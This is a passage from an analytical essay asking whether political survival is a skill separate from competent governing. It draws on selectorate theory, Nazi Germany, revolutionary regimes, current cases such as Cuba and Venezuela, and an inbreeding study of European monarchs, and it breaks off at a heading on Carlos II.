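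The view would be in serious doubt if misrule raised the annual breakdown rate no more in regimes exposed to abler rivals than in sheltered ones. The same would be true if ability measured in advance made no difference to who won across a long series of contests, with data on losers as well as winners. Defenders could still reply that humans differ little in ability. They would then keep the forecast about AI but lose most of the support that human history was supposed to provide.

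Shelter from rivals inside a country is harder to classify. Able rivals may be missing because they emigrated or never took an interest in politics, or because the ruler spotted them early and had them jailed or posted abroad. A ruler who does this for thirty years while the harvests fail has created his own shelter, so luck alone seems a poor explanation for his weak competition.

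## The case that staying in power is a separate skill

A third view of long misrule is that many regimes that look stupid are good at the one task that matters to them, keeping office. A ruler can be skilled at spotting able rivals early and jailing them even if the harvests fail every year. On this view, such regimes govern badly because governing well would do little for them, or would even weaken their hold on power. If that is right, political skill and governing competence are different abilities, and a long record of failed policies is weak evidence about whether a regime will last.

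The best-known account of why governing badly can help leaders keep power is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and they explain policy mainly by two numbers. W is the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs, and S is the size of the selectorate, the group from which the leader draws that coalition. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) puts the selectorate at 197 barons and the pope when Richard I of England died in 1199. In the Soviet Union it included nearly every citizen, since almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam needed the support of only the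 Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

### How a small coalition keeps a ruler in office

Each year the leader has revenue R. He can spend it on public goods, such as defence, the rule of law and public health, which benefit everyone. He can also spend it on private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs, which go only to members of his coalition. He keeps the rest.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If he needs only ten supporters to stay in power, he can give them $100 each instead, which they would prefer. With more than fifty supporters, each would get less than $20 in cash, so they would prefer the public good.

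Cash alone doesn't explain loyalty, because a rival can offer cash too. He will promise anything to the colonels he needs for a coup, but nobody can hold him to it. Once in power, he will want people he likes and trusts, who may come from anywhere in the selectorate. In the model, nobody knows beforehand whom he will prefer, so each colonel has only a W/S chance of a lasting place.

Suppose R is $1 billion, S is 1 million people, and every ruler hands out all of R as private rewards. A supporter of the current ruler receives R/W. Under a challenger, the same person has a W/S chance of receiving R/W, so their expected reward is W/S × R/W = R/S, or $1,000.

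| | W = 1,000 | W = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the present ruler (R/W) | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of a place under a challenger (W/S) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Expected reward from a challenger (R/S) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the small coalition, a supporter who changes sides gives up $1 million for an expected $1,000. In the large coalition, he gives up $2,000 for the same expected $1,000, so a strong dislike of the ruler might be enough to make him switch.

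The example exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out what the challenger pays on the first day. In the full model he offers his entire first budget to the people who bring him to power, so a defector from the small coalition gets $1 million at once and only then faces the lottery. If we keep only private rewards and count every dollar as equally valuable, the least the present ruler can spend each year to match that offer is

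m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S),

where δ is what a dollar next year is worth to a supporter today. With δ at 0.9, he must spend about $100 million a year on the small coalition and $182 million on the large one, so he keeps most of the money either way. Public goods would widen the gap, because people who lose their place in a large coalition still enjoy the roads and courts, and so risk less by defecting. Patient supporters are also cheaper to keep. With δ at 0.5, the small coalition would cost about $500 million.

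The ruler in this model never falls, because he always spends just enough to keep his supporters. To predict that rulers with small coalitions last longer, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have to add the hypothesis that leftover money serves as a reserve for buying loyalty in a crisis. The model provides a firmer explanation of why such rulers govern badly. If an autocrat spends on schools instead of his generals, a rival can outbid him for the generals' support, so bad policy often helps him stay in power.

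Staying in power doesn't require a gifted ruler. Leopold II plundered the Congo in the late nineteenth century with the support of a small armed force, the Force Publique. He couldn't do the same in Belgium, where he was a constitutional king and had to work with an elected parliament. Since he ruled both places, his talents can't explain the difference.

Staying in power takes more skill when a ruler doesn't know exactly whom he needs and what they would accept. In a Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that a ruler who pays his supporters too little risks losing them. If he pays them too much for too long, they begin to suspect that he is planning a purge, and may plot a coup to prevent it.

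### Trouble with the evidence

Nobody has a direct count of W or S for most countries. The 2003 book estimates them partly from components of Polity, a standard score of how democratic a country is, so a country with a large W is nearly always a democracy. To separate W from democracy, the book's statistical tests controlled only for the part of the democracy score that W and S could not predict.

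Clarke and Stone (2006) point out in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that this method attributes to W every effect it shares with democracy. They reran the tests with the democracy score itself, and most of the book's important findings on policy did not hold up. For example, in the original test on government spending as a share of the economy, the coefficient on W was 2.32, meaning that larger coalitions went with higher spending, as the theory predicts. In the corrected test, the coefficient was −4.47.

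A defender could reply that no regression can separate two measures well when they come from much the same data. But Clarke and Stone also tried a measure of coalition size that they thought fitted the theory better, and the predictions failed again. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, extends the complaint about measurement to the book's claims about how long rulers survive. It also questions whether the two concepts mean much where no formal rules govern who takes over. Iran in 2026 is a good example, since an outsider could argue for a winning coalition of six men, of the officer corps, or of everyone who filled the squares at night.

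Geddes and colleagues instead object that the theory defines a regime by the sizes of W and S and holds them fixed, so it can't explain why a regime ends. They also care more about whose interests a government represents than how many people's support it needs. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta of officers from another, W and S may stay the same even though everyone who held power has lost it.

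The objection is right about the original model. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) partly answers it by adding a revolutionary who wants to replace the institutions themselves. In this version, freedom of assembly and a free press make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help rebels organise. A ruler who gets his revenue from oil or foreign aid can do without the productivity, so he responds to unrest by suppressing these freedoms. One who depends on taxes is more likely to offer the public more and to democratise. But rulers in this version still survive in every period, so it explains why they change the rules better than it explains why they lose power. In the Harvard talk, the speakers conceded that for twenty-five years they had studied "a very static theory".

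The moderator of that talk asked about the East Asian countries that grew rich under narrow dictatorships. Bueno de Mesquita answered that growth varies much more when coalitions are small, and that a ruler who sees an uprising coming may do better to widen his coalition, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana. Both answers are plausible, but they allow a dictator with a small coalition to govern well or badly, so the theory has to specify in advance which to expect. Later work makes such a prediction for coups. As a small coalition grows, each member's private rewards shrink before public goods make up the loss, so members are worst off at some small or middling size. *Coups* (2025) puts the danger of a coup near that size.

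### Disorder as an instrument

Selectorate theory attributes bad government mostly to money being spent on other things. In *Africa Works* (1999), Patrick Chabal and Jean-Pascal Daloz argued that disorder itself can be useful to people in power. According to *Disorder as Political Instrument* (1999), the African Studies Centre Leiden's notice for a seminar on the book, they asked whether African political systems were really becoming institutions, or whether personal ties between patrons and clients still prevailed, "purposely and profitably".

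A customs office shows how bad administration might help a ruler stay in power. If the duty a trader pays depends on whom he knows rather than on the published rate, he needs a protector, who can ask for money or votes in return. A president who made officials charge everyone the published rate would raise more revenue but lose a way to reward his friends.

Critics often complained that the book was too broad, according to *Disorder as Political Instrument* (African Arguments, 2025), a reassessment of Chabal's work. The same article applies his ideas to the United States and says it is increasingly hard to maintain that Western politics runs through formal channels and African politics through informal ones. Botswana is one counterexample within Africa. Its state has been fairly orderly, and its ruling party held power from independence in 1966 until it lost an election in 2024, longer than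 most of the continent's disorderly regimes.

It is also easier to show that a ruler profits from disorder than that he chose it. A president with an empty treasury may let customs officers live on bribes because he can't pay them, but the bribes still tie them to him. If oil revenue then triples and he still doesn't pay or supervise them, it is more likely that he is using disorder as an instrument.

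### Nazi Germany

Hitler came to power through a bargain among a few people. His party won about a third of the vote in November 1932, less than in July. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, helped persuade President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen and his conservative allies thought Hitler would depend on them, but within two years they could no longer control him.

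Hitler governed in a disorderly way. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) quotes an adjutant who recalled that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents, and believed that many problems sorted themselves out if nobody interfered. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, his only link to the ministries, begged for a chance to report on urgent business that had piled up for nearly seven weeks. The cabinet stopped meeting from mid-1934, according to Evans in *The Nature of the Third Reich*, or definitively by early 1938, according to Kershaw. Hitler also appointed special authorities who answered only to him and competed with ministries and party offices for the same work. He did not send his economics minister a copy of his major 1936 memorandum on the economy.

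In Kershaw's account, Hitler put off taking sides in his subordinates' disputes until somebody won, partly because he believed in struggle and partly because he had to protect his image of infallibility from quarrels and unpopular decisions. The chaos was therefore largely a by-product of how he protected his position, and Kershaw finds no policy of dividing subordinates in order to rule them. This gives some support to the third view, but it counts against the idea that Hitler used disorder deliberately.

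Historians disagree about how much power this left Hitler. Norman Rich wrote that "Hitler was master in the Third Reich", while Hans Mommsen called him "in many ways a weak dictator" (Williamson, *Was Hitler a Weak Dictator?*). Mommsen thought that subordinates took most of the initiative. According to The Independent's obituary, *Hans Mommsen*, he believed that even the Holocaust was largely the result of turf wars between factions trying to please Hitler.

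Kershaw agrees that much of the initiative came from below, but he doesn't think this made Hitler weak. His title comes from an official who said in 1934 that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer", which meant guessing what Hitler wanted and doing it without waiting for orders. In May 1942, Arthur Greiser, who governed part of annexed Poland, recommended killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. When others wanted to consult Hitler, Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask him again.

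Mommsen seems right about how the Nazi regime made many of its decisions. But a ruler whose officials race to carry out his wishes unasked has a great deal of effective power. To call Hitler weak, we would want cases in which his subordinates stopped him from getting something important that he clearly wanted, and Kershaw finds it hard to see who could have stopped him after February 1938.

Hitler worked harder at keeping power than at governing. When the senior Nazi Gregor Strasser resigned in December 1932, Hitler appealed to the regional party leaders in person and they united behind him. He kept widely disliked men such as Julius Streicher because they had been loyal early on, and he watched for any growth in his subordinates' power that might threaten his own. The historian Wolfgang Mommsen called him "a skilful manipulator rather than a statesman" in a review (Mommsen (1999), in *Working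 towards the Führer*).

Yet the Nazi regime lasted only twelve years, and foreign armies destroyed it. Kershaw rejects the argument that Hitler was secure apart from the lost war, because the war was central to what the Nazis wanted and they could not have put it off. He also doubts that the regime could have outlived Hitler the way the Soviet system outlived Stalin, because Hitler never allowed any institution that might choose a successor.

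Germany therefore supports the third view only in part. Hitler remained safe from nearly everyone at home while his administration broke down, and the officers who tried to kill him in 1944 knew that they had little popular support. But he lost power through wars that a more competent government would not have started. We judge governing competence partly by defence, and a ruler with strong enemies can't stay in power for long without it, so the skill of staying in power is not entirely separate from the skill of governing.

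### What would count against the view

No historical evidence could contradict the third view if we count every ruler who survives as skilled and every ruler who falls as unskilled, for example by saying that Hitler's political skill ran out in 1941. Stalin killed many of his closest colleagues and died in office, which looks like ruthless skill. Hitler kept most of his closest colleagues, which we could call skill at cultivating loyalty, and he thought Stalin must be mad to carry out the purges. Because the view fits both men equally well, we could not have used it to predict which of them was making a mistake.

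As with intelligence, a fair test has to measure skill in advance. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tried something similar with institutions in the Growth Lab talk, where they presented estimates of political danger based on data one or two years older than the events. The estimates put Egypt at the highest risk of a coup in 2011, followed by Tunisia, and rated Saudi Arabia as safe. The presidents of Egypt and Tunisia both fell early that year. This is better than inferring the danger from the fact that they fell. But the speakers chose their examples years later and gave no count of false alarms. The loosely edited transcript also credits the model with predicting a coup in Sudan in 2020, although Sudan's coups came in 2019 and 2021.

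These estimates don't measure the skill of any particular ruler. To measure that, researchers could collect the letters, minutes and police reports from each ruler's first three years in office and give them, with the names removed, to historians who don't know what happened next. The historians would score how well the ruler judged whose support he needed, whether he noticed plots in time, and whether he stopped his rivals from uniting. They would score his government's work separately. Researchers would then compare rulers with similar institutions, incomes and foreign enemies over the following ten years.

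If rulers who scored low on political skill had a 10% chance of falling each year and those who scored high had a 5% chance, about 35% of the low scorers and 60% of the high scorers would still be in office after ten years. With a hundred rulers in each group, that difference would be hard to miss. If both groups fell equally often, political skill would not explain survival. If the rulers who scored well on politics nearly always governed well too, political skill would be real but not separate from skill at governing.

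Rulers who fought their way to power have all had to defeat rivals, so their scores might differ too little to show much. Including hereditary monarchs would widen the range, since many never had to beat anyone. Carlos II, for example, would score close to zero, yet he kept his throne until he died. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that monarchs also inherit a title people accept.

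## How long badly performing regimes have lasted

Nobody has scored rulers' political skill in this way, but political scientists have measured how long several hundred regimes lasted, and some of the longest-lived governed terribly. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) studies autocracies that came out of a social revolution, in which a movement from outside the state violently overthrows the regime, the old state collapses, and the new rulers set about remaking society. This definition excludes military coups, and also the Nazi takeover, because the Nazis took office through existing institutions.

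Levitsky and Way started from a list of 355 autocracies since 1900, drawing on data from Geddes and colleagues, and also checked 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year. They found twenty revolutionary regimes, 71% of which survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19% of other autocracies. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and the Mexican regime 85, and those in China, Cuba and Vietnam have all lasted more than sixty.

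### The annual risk

Suppose that a regime faces the same risk of ending every year. If S is the share of regimes still in power after thirty years, the annual breakdown rate is

r = 1 − S^(1/30).

For the revolutionary regimes this gives a risk of 1 − 0.71^(1/30), or about 1.1%, and for the other autocracies about 5.4%. The risk for revolutionary regimes is 21% of the risk for the others. Levitsky and Way estimated "barely a fifth", so a constant risk fits their result well.

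At those rates, the average revolutionary regime would last about 88 years, nearly five times as long as the average ordinary autocracy, which would last about 19. Levitsky and Way, however, report that revolutionary regimes survived nearly three times as long on average. The figures probably differ because nine of the twenty revolutionary regimes were still in power when Levitsky and Way wrote, so their full lifespans were unknown.

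The 71% figure also seems to leave out the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which fell within months. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) ends its analysis in 2015. A survival curve calculated from the dates on the list, with the same end year, gives 71% without these two governments and 64% with them. Leaving them out is fair, since the data also omit ordinary autocracies that fell that quickly.

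The small number of cases is a more serious problem. Only five of the other eighteen regimes fell within thirty years, so chance alone could move the 71% survival rate by twenty points. But even if only 50% had survived, the annual rate of falling would be 2.3%, less than half that of other autocracies.

The advantage shrinks if we compare revolutionary regimes only with other autocracies that have a ruling party. Their yearly risk of collapse is then less than half that of the other regimes, rather than a fifth, so some of their durability may come from having a party. Levitsky and Way reply that the party often resulted from the revolution. Fidel Castro, for example, governed Cuba for six years without one.

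### Three regimes that survived catastrophe

In June 1941 the German army invaded the Soviet Union, and Stalin was largely to blame for how badly the first weeks went. He had purged 90% of his top officers a few years earlier, ignored repeated intelligence reports of an imminent attack, and ordered his army to dismantle existing fortifications. Whole divisions lost contact with their commanders. Several days into the invasion, Stalin withdrew to his country house. A few Politburo members went there uninvited and, according to one account that Levitsky and Way cite, found him slumped in an armchair in the dark, apparently expecting them to arrest him.

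Stalin stayed in charge, and Soviet communism lasted another fifty years. Defeats in the First World War had helped to bring down the tsar, so Russians did not put up with every ruler who lost battles. The Soviet government also recovered from its catastrophic failure and won the war, which took a great deal of competence in industry and defence.

China's Communist Party survived a policy failure that killed millions of people. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly by moving peasants into huge communes and having many of them make steel. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

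The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao in the summer of 1959. Mao had the letter circulated, denounced Peng and dismissed him. Other leaders who had doubts went along, and the army did not rebel. By 1962 Liu Shaoqi and others had reversed much of the policy, but only after millions had starved. Mao kept enough power to destroy Liu a few years later in the Cultural Revolution, and the party still governs China.

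The Kim family kept power in North Korea through the famine of the 1990s, which came at a dangerous time for the regime. The Soviet collapse had cut off cheap fuel and fertiliser, Kim Il-sung died in 1994 after ruling for more than four decades, and floods ruined crops the next year. The state stopped delivering regular rations to much of the population. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to two million or more, in a country of a little over 20 million. Kim Jong-il, who succeeded his father, put the army first, accepted foreign food aid and tolerated some of the markets where people bought what the state no longer supplied. When he died in 2011, his own son took over.

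These three cases show that a regime can outlast almost any domestic disaster, but they are famous partly because the regimes survived. In Ethiopia, anger over a famine that Emperor Haile Selassie's government had tried to conceal helped the officers who deposed him in 1974. Those officers then presided over a worse famine in the 1980s and stayed in power until rebels defeated them in 1991. Famine alone is a poor predictor of whether a regime falls. Most of its victims are unarmed rural people with little contact with one another, while the soldiers and officials a ruler needs are usually fed first.

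### What holds such regimes together

Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionary regimes last because of the conflicts they provoke. New revolutionary rulers make powerful enemies by seizing property, attacking religious authorities or trying to spread the revolution abroad. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions they study. War destroyed some of the new regimes, including the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, but it tended to leave the survivors with what Levitsky and Way call three pillars: a cohesive ruling elite, strong and loyal security forces, and weakened or destroyed rival centers of power.

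One reason such regimes last is a cohesive elite, whose members may hate each other but don't join the opposition. After Lenin fell ill, Leon Trotsky had more prestige than Stalin and despised him. He still pledged loyalty to Stalin's group after it had shut him out, because he feared splitting the party while foreign powers threatened it. In Zambia, which had no revolution like Russia's, members of the ruling party deserted in large numbers during an economic crisis, and the one-party regime collapsed in 1991.

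Another pillar is a strong and loyal army, police force and intelligence service. Revolutionaries usually build these from their own fighters, so the generals and the party leaders are often the same people. Rulers who inherit an army find it much harder to secure its loyalty. When Kwame Nkrumah tried to introduce party cells and political commissars into Ghana's army, the officers resisted, and their anger contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966.

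Revolutionary wars also give rulers the means to destroy rivals and independent centres of power, such as other parties, landowners, churches and trade unions. Ordinary people may be just as angry afterwards, but they have no organisation to act through. In Poland and the Philippines, by contrast, unions and churches helped bring down dictatorships.

Together the pillars explain reasonably well why Soviet, Chinese and Cuban leaders could fail so badly without losing power, but the way they are defined weakens them as predictors. Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if senior figures rarely defect, even in a crisis, and an army loyal if it almost never attempts a coup. Defections and coups are among the main ways autocracies end, so a regime that falls in a coup almost automatically scores low on loyalty. Revolutionary origin is a better predictor in this respect, because an observer can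 identify it decades before anyone knows how long the regime will last.

According to a review of Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), only six of the twenty regimes fully developed all three pillars in their theory: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Albania and Angola. Algeria's regime has lasted six decades with only one pillar, and those in Rwanda and Eritrea have lasted without a cohesive elite. The reviewer also doubts that Angola belongs among the six, because an opposition party holds more than 40% of the seats in its parliament.

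Levitsky and Way's list of twenty leaves out thirteen regimes that they judged to be under foreign control, including North Korea, Mongolia and Laos, which scholars usually regard as revolutionary. The reviewer would have included these three, and points out that Cuba, Vietnam and Angola also had powerful foreign patrons. North Korea, Mongolia and Laos each lasted more than thirty years, so adding them would raise the 71% to about 76%.

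The reviewer also mentions six communist regimes in Eastern Europe that did not come out of revolutions. Most developed all three pillars and lasted about four decades, so communist methods of rule may explain some of the durability that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution.

### Whether failure shortens rule

A regime can last a long time in spite of bad government, even if bad government makes it more likely to fall. To find out whether bad government has this effect, we need to compare the same kind of regime in good and bad years.

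Przeworski found that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but he measured how long countries stayed autocratic, which does not count one dictatorship replacing another as a change. In a hypothetical example, 5 out of 100 dictatorships fall in normal years, and 2 of those become democracies while 3 become new dictatorships. In a crisis, 10 out of 100 fall, and 2 become democracies while 8 become new dictatorships. A researcher who counts only moves to democracy would find a rate of 2% in both groups and conclude that crises do not destabilise dictatorships, even though they double the risk that rulers lose power.

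Such an error could occur often in the real data because, according to Geddes and colleagues, more than half of all breakdowns of autocratic regimes after the Second World War led to another autocracy.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) separately dates more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. Regimes were more likely to break down when income was low or when growth was slow or negative. The relation is especially clear from the start of the First World War until a few years after the end of the Cold War. It seems weaker in other periods, so the risk to a ruler today may be somewhat lower than it was in those decades.

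This is the best evidence that failure shortens rule, but breakdown in these data doesn't always mean that the rulers lost power. A regime also ends if its leaders substantially change the rules themselves, for example by holding real elections or by abolishing them. Coups and these changes from within are the most common endings. Djuve and colleagues also count relatively small changes as the start of a new regime. For the years that both data sets cover, they find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Djuve and colleagues divide Iran's monarchy at the Allied invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, though the Shah stayed on the throne after the coup.

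Some of the recorded breakdowns could therefore be cases in which a ruler changed the rules to survive a slump. Popular uprisings are less ambiguous, and they are strongly related to low income. It is less certain whether a slump brings down the people in charge or makes them reorganise.

The threat of a coup may also cause low growth. Investors who expect a coup take their money out, so growth falls before the coup happens. Growth also depends on luck, such as the price of oil, and not only on how competently a regime governs.

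Many badly run regimes could last for decades even if bad performance made breakdown much more likely. If persistently bad performance doubled every regime's annual risk of breakdown, an ordinary autocracy's risk would rise from 5.4% to 10.8%, and only about 3% of such regimes would last thirty years. A revolutionary regime's risk would rise from 1.1% to about 2.3%, and half would last that long. A badly run revolutionary regime would then be far more likely to last thirty years than a well-run ordinary autocracy. The doubling is only an assumption, but it shows that long periods of misrule could be common among revolutionary regimes even if misrule weakened every regime.

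### Older regimes and much older states

The constant-risk calculation assumes that a sixty-year-old regime is no more likely to fall than a six-year-old one. Samuel Arbesman found roughly this pattern among ancient empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). They lasted about 220 years on average, and an empire's age made no difference to its chance of collapse.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, a study of hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest several possible reasons, including environmental damage and growing inequality, but the pattern does not show which of these, if any, made old states fragile.

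Neither result applies easily to modern rulers. An empire can last through many dynasties and civil wars, so its lifespan is a poor measure of how long one group stayed in charge. No revolutionary regime on Levitsky and Way's list has yet lasted a hundred years.

The list allows a rough check on whether the risk of a regime ending changes with age. Leaving out Finland and Hungary, the revolutionary regimes had five endings in about 444 combined years of rule during their first 30 years, or 1.1% a year. After 30 years they had four endings in about 322 combined years up to 2022, or 1.2% a year. These similar rates are only weak evidence of a constant risk, because three of the four late endings, in Albania, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, came in 1990 and 1991 as communism collapsed across Europe, and so are closer to one event than three.

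Levitsky and Way expect revolutionary regimes to weaken slowly as their founders die, ambition and patronage replace belief, and younger officers become less willing to fire on crowds. One study they cite found that Soviet leaders used large-scale force against protesters much less often from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had gone. Surveillance and party control of the army tend to last longer. If they are right, old revolutionary regimes should become more sensitive to economic failure, because loyalty increasingly depends on what the regime can pay.

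### Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria

Events since late 2024 have tested four regimes with very poor economic records. Iran's regime has, at least formally, survived the killing of its supreme leader, and Outlook India found no announcement that the authorities had begun the constitutional procedure for replacing a leader who can't do his job. But the clergy's control has weakened. Hindustan Times reports that ministries no longer need the supreme leader's office to approve their appointments, and that for the first time in decades, the intelligence minister is not a cleric.

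Cuba is perhaps the clearest current example of a government that fails to provide basic services but stays in power. On 2 December its grid could supply 1,135 megawatts against a demand of 2,800, and the grid had collapsed completely nine times during the year, according to América TeVé's *Díaz-Canel promete empleo y “justicia social” con la transición energética* (2026). The United Nations' economic commission for the region projects that the economy will shrink by 10.3% in 2026. Yet Miguel Díaz-Canel is still president and head of the Communist Party. The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026) cites a betting market that put his chance of losing the party post by the end of the year at 4%.

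The Cuban government's share of the blame for this failure is open to dispute. Fakti.bg's *Cuba in the Grip of Crisis*, which follows a report by the German broadcaster ARD, says that shortages became dramatically worse after the United States blocked oil deliveries. But elDiarioAR's *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* points out that the blackouts began long before that. For decades the state put money into hotels, many of them nearly empty, while its power stations decayed. Electricity, gas and water received about 11% of investment in 2023 and 37% in 2025, by which time the grid was already failing. The government also punishes protesters harshly. Bad policy made Cuba vulnerable and American pressure then made things much worse, so the government's survival is evidence about how regimes fare under both.

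In Venezuela, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over two days later on the supreme court's orders. In late November she was still in office and had set no date for elections, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). Her brother leads the National Assembly. If a regime means the group that rules, Venezuela's regime has survived Maduro's removal.

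Others would say the old regime is finished. Washington Hispanic's *Figuras chavistas levantan la voz contra el 'delcysmo'* quotes Elías Jaua, once Hugo Chávez's vice-president, who believes the country is under the tutelage of an occupying power. The White House says a new agreement gives the United States majority control of more than 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil. The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) cites Jon Lee Anderson of The New Yorker, who reports that Americans in Caracas are widely understood to be running the country. According to AGC Communication News' *VENEZUELA. Delcy Rodriguez afferma di essere la persona giusta*, the American State Department says the agreed plan is for Rodríguez to leave the presidency in 2027.

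Geddes and colleagues have separate categories for countries under foreign occupation and for provisional governments that oversee a move to democracy. A researcher could put Venezuela in either category, or count it as a continuation of the same autocracy, depending on who really decides policy in Caracas.

Syria is much easier to classify. After more than thirteen years of uprising and civil war, rebels took Damascus in December 2024 and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. His regime ended then, whatever kind of government eventually replaces it.

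| Regime | Among the twenty revolutionary regimes? | How it counts in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, since 1979 | Yes | Still in power after 47 years |
| Cuba, since 1959 | Yes | Still in power after 67 years |
| Venezuela, since 1999 | No, Chávez won an election | An ending after 27 years, a survival, or a case to set aside |
| Syria, 1963 to 2024 | No, the Ba'ath Party took power in a coup | An ending after 61 years |

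Syria's collapse does not change the 19% thirty-year figure for ordinary autocracies, because the regime had passed thirty years long before. It does add one breakdown to the count behind their annual breakdown rate. The fall of Iran's and Cuba's regimes would have a larger effect on the figures for revolutionary regimes, because that group is so small. If both had fallen in 2026, the annual breakdown rate for revolutionary regimes past thirty years would have risen from about 1.2% to 1.8%.

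### Data that could measure the effect of failure

A better study would begin with shocks that rulers did not cause, such as droughts, earthquakes or a sudden drop in the price of the main export. It would include every regime that suffered one, whether or not the regime survived, and measure how well each government responded, for instance by deaths relative to the size of the harvest failure. This would separate bad government from bad luck much better than growth figures do.

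Researchers would also need to record who held power afterwards, so that a ruler who rewrites the constitution and stays in power doesn't count as having fallen. They would have to compare regimes with similar origins and similar foreign enemies, since a revolutionary army or a hostile neighbour could easily matter more than the quality of the response.

Ordinary autocracies have probably broken down often enough for a study to test whether bad performance raises the risk of breakdown. With equal numbers of good and bad performers, a study needs about 65 breakdowns to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk at the usual 5% significance level. If good performers break down at a rate of 5% a year and bad performers at 10%, that means roughly 870 years of rule, and Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 yearly observations. But researchers lack a good measure of performance for each of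 those years.

There have been too few revolutionary regimes to do the same study on them. At rates of 1.1% and 2.2%, it would need nearly 4,000 years of rule, but by 2022 all twenty regimes had ruled for a combined total of about 770 years.

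## What a ruler's ability changes

Hereditary monarchies are better than modern autocracies for testing what an incapable ruler does to a country. Europe had hundreds of reigns, and most kings inherited their thrones, so their ability had little to do with how they came to power. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer study 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800 and find that incapable monarchs badly damaged their states. There is much less evidence on whether this damage cost the monarchs their thrones.

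### Inbreeding as a natural experiment

In 1913 the biologist Frederick Adams Woods graded these reigns, marking each ruler's mental ability and the state's performance as good, bad or in between. When a ruler was one standard deviation abler than average, the state tended to perform 0.62 standard deviations better. But a prosperous court might have raised abler princes, and Woods may have rated some kings' ability lower because he knew how their reigns ended.

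Ottinger and Voigtländer avoid both problems by using an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause, here the ruler's ability. Their variable is the ruler's coefficient of inbreeding. A child of related parents is more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both, which lowers mental ability on average. Under hereditary succession, the eldest son usually became king however badly inbreeding had affected him.

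The method fails if kings married their relatives for reasons connected with the condition of their kingdoms. A king in difficulties might marry a cousin to keep an ally, and so leave his son a weak country as well as a poor genetic inheritance. He probably wouldn't have known about the genetic harm. For their *Supplement to History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer asked six historians whether European nobles knew that inbreeding could harm their children, and none had seen evidence that they did. One pointed out that people inbreed domestic animals to preserve traits they like.

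A better safeguard is what Ottinger and Voigtländer call hidden inbreeding, which comes from the more distant ancestors a ruler's parents share. The parents of Adolf Frederick, king of Sweden from 1751 to 1771, were first cousins, which by itself gives an inbreeding coefficient of 0.0625. Hidden inbreeding raised his actual coefficient to nearly 0.125, about the same as for the child of an uncle and niece. A king who married his cousin to save an alliance had no control over the hidden part. When Ottinger and Voigtländer use only that part, the estimated effect of ability on state performance hardly changes.

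The main estimate comes from a single division. Rulers who were one standard deviation more inbred scored 0.314 standard deviations lower on ability, and their states scored 0.253 lower on performance. If inbreeding harmed the state only through the ruler's ability, the effect of ability is

0.253 / 0.314 ≈ 0.8.

Replacing an incapable ruler with a capable one would raise Woods's mark for the state by about 1.6 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Ottinger and Voigtländer repeat the calculation for the state's territory, measured from historical maps, and for its urban population.

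| Outcome over a reign | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| State performance (Woods's marks) | 0.25 standard deviations worse | 0.8 standard deviations better |
| Territory | 5% less | 16% more |
| Urban population | 4% less | 14% more |

These estimates are based on 238 reigns for state performance and just over 200 for the other outcomes, because usable family trees don't exist for the remaining reigns.

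Abler rulers seem to have gained land by choosing their wars better. They fought fewer foreign wars, and their armies lost a smaller share of their battles. Nearly all the extra urban population under abler rulers came from cities they captured or avoided losing. Cities that stayed within the borders throughout a reign grew no faster under them. Abler rulers may still have made their subjects richer. In rough estimates of national income for six of the states, a ruler one standard deviation more able added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, which was close to the average growth rate at the time.

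### Carlos II and the kings who followed him

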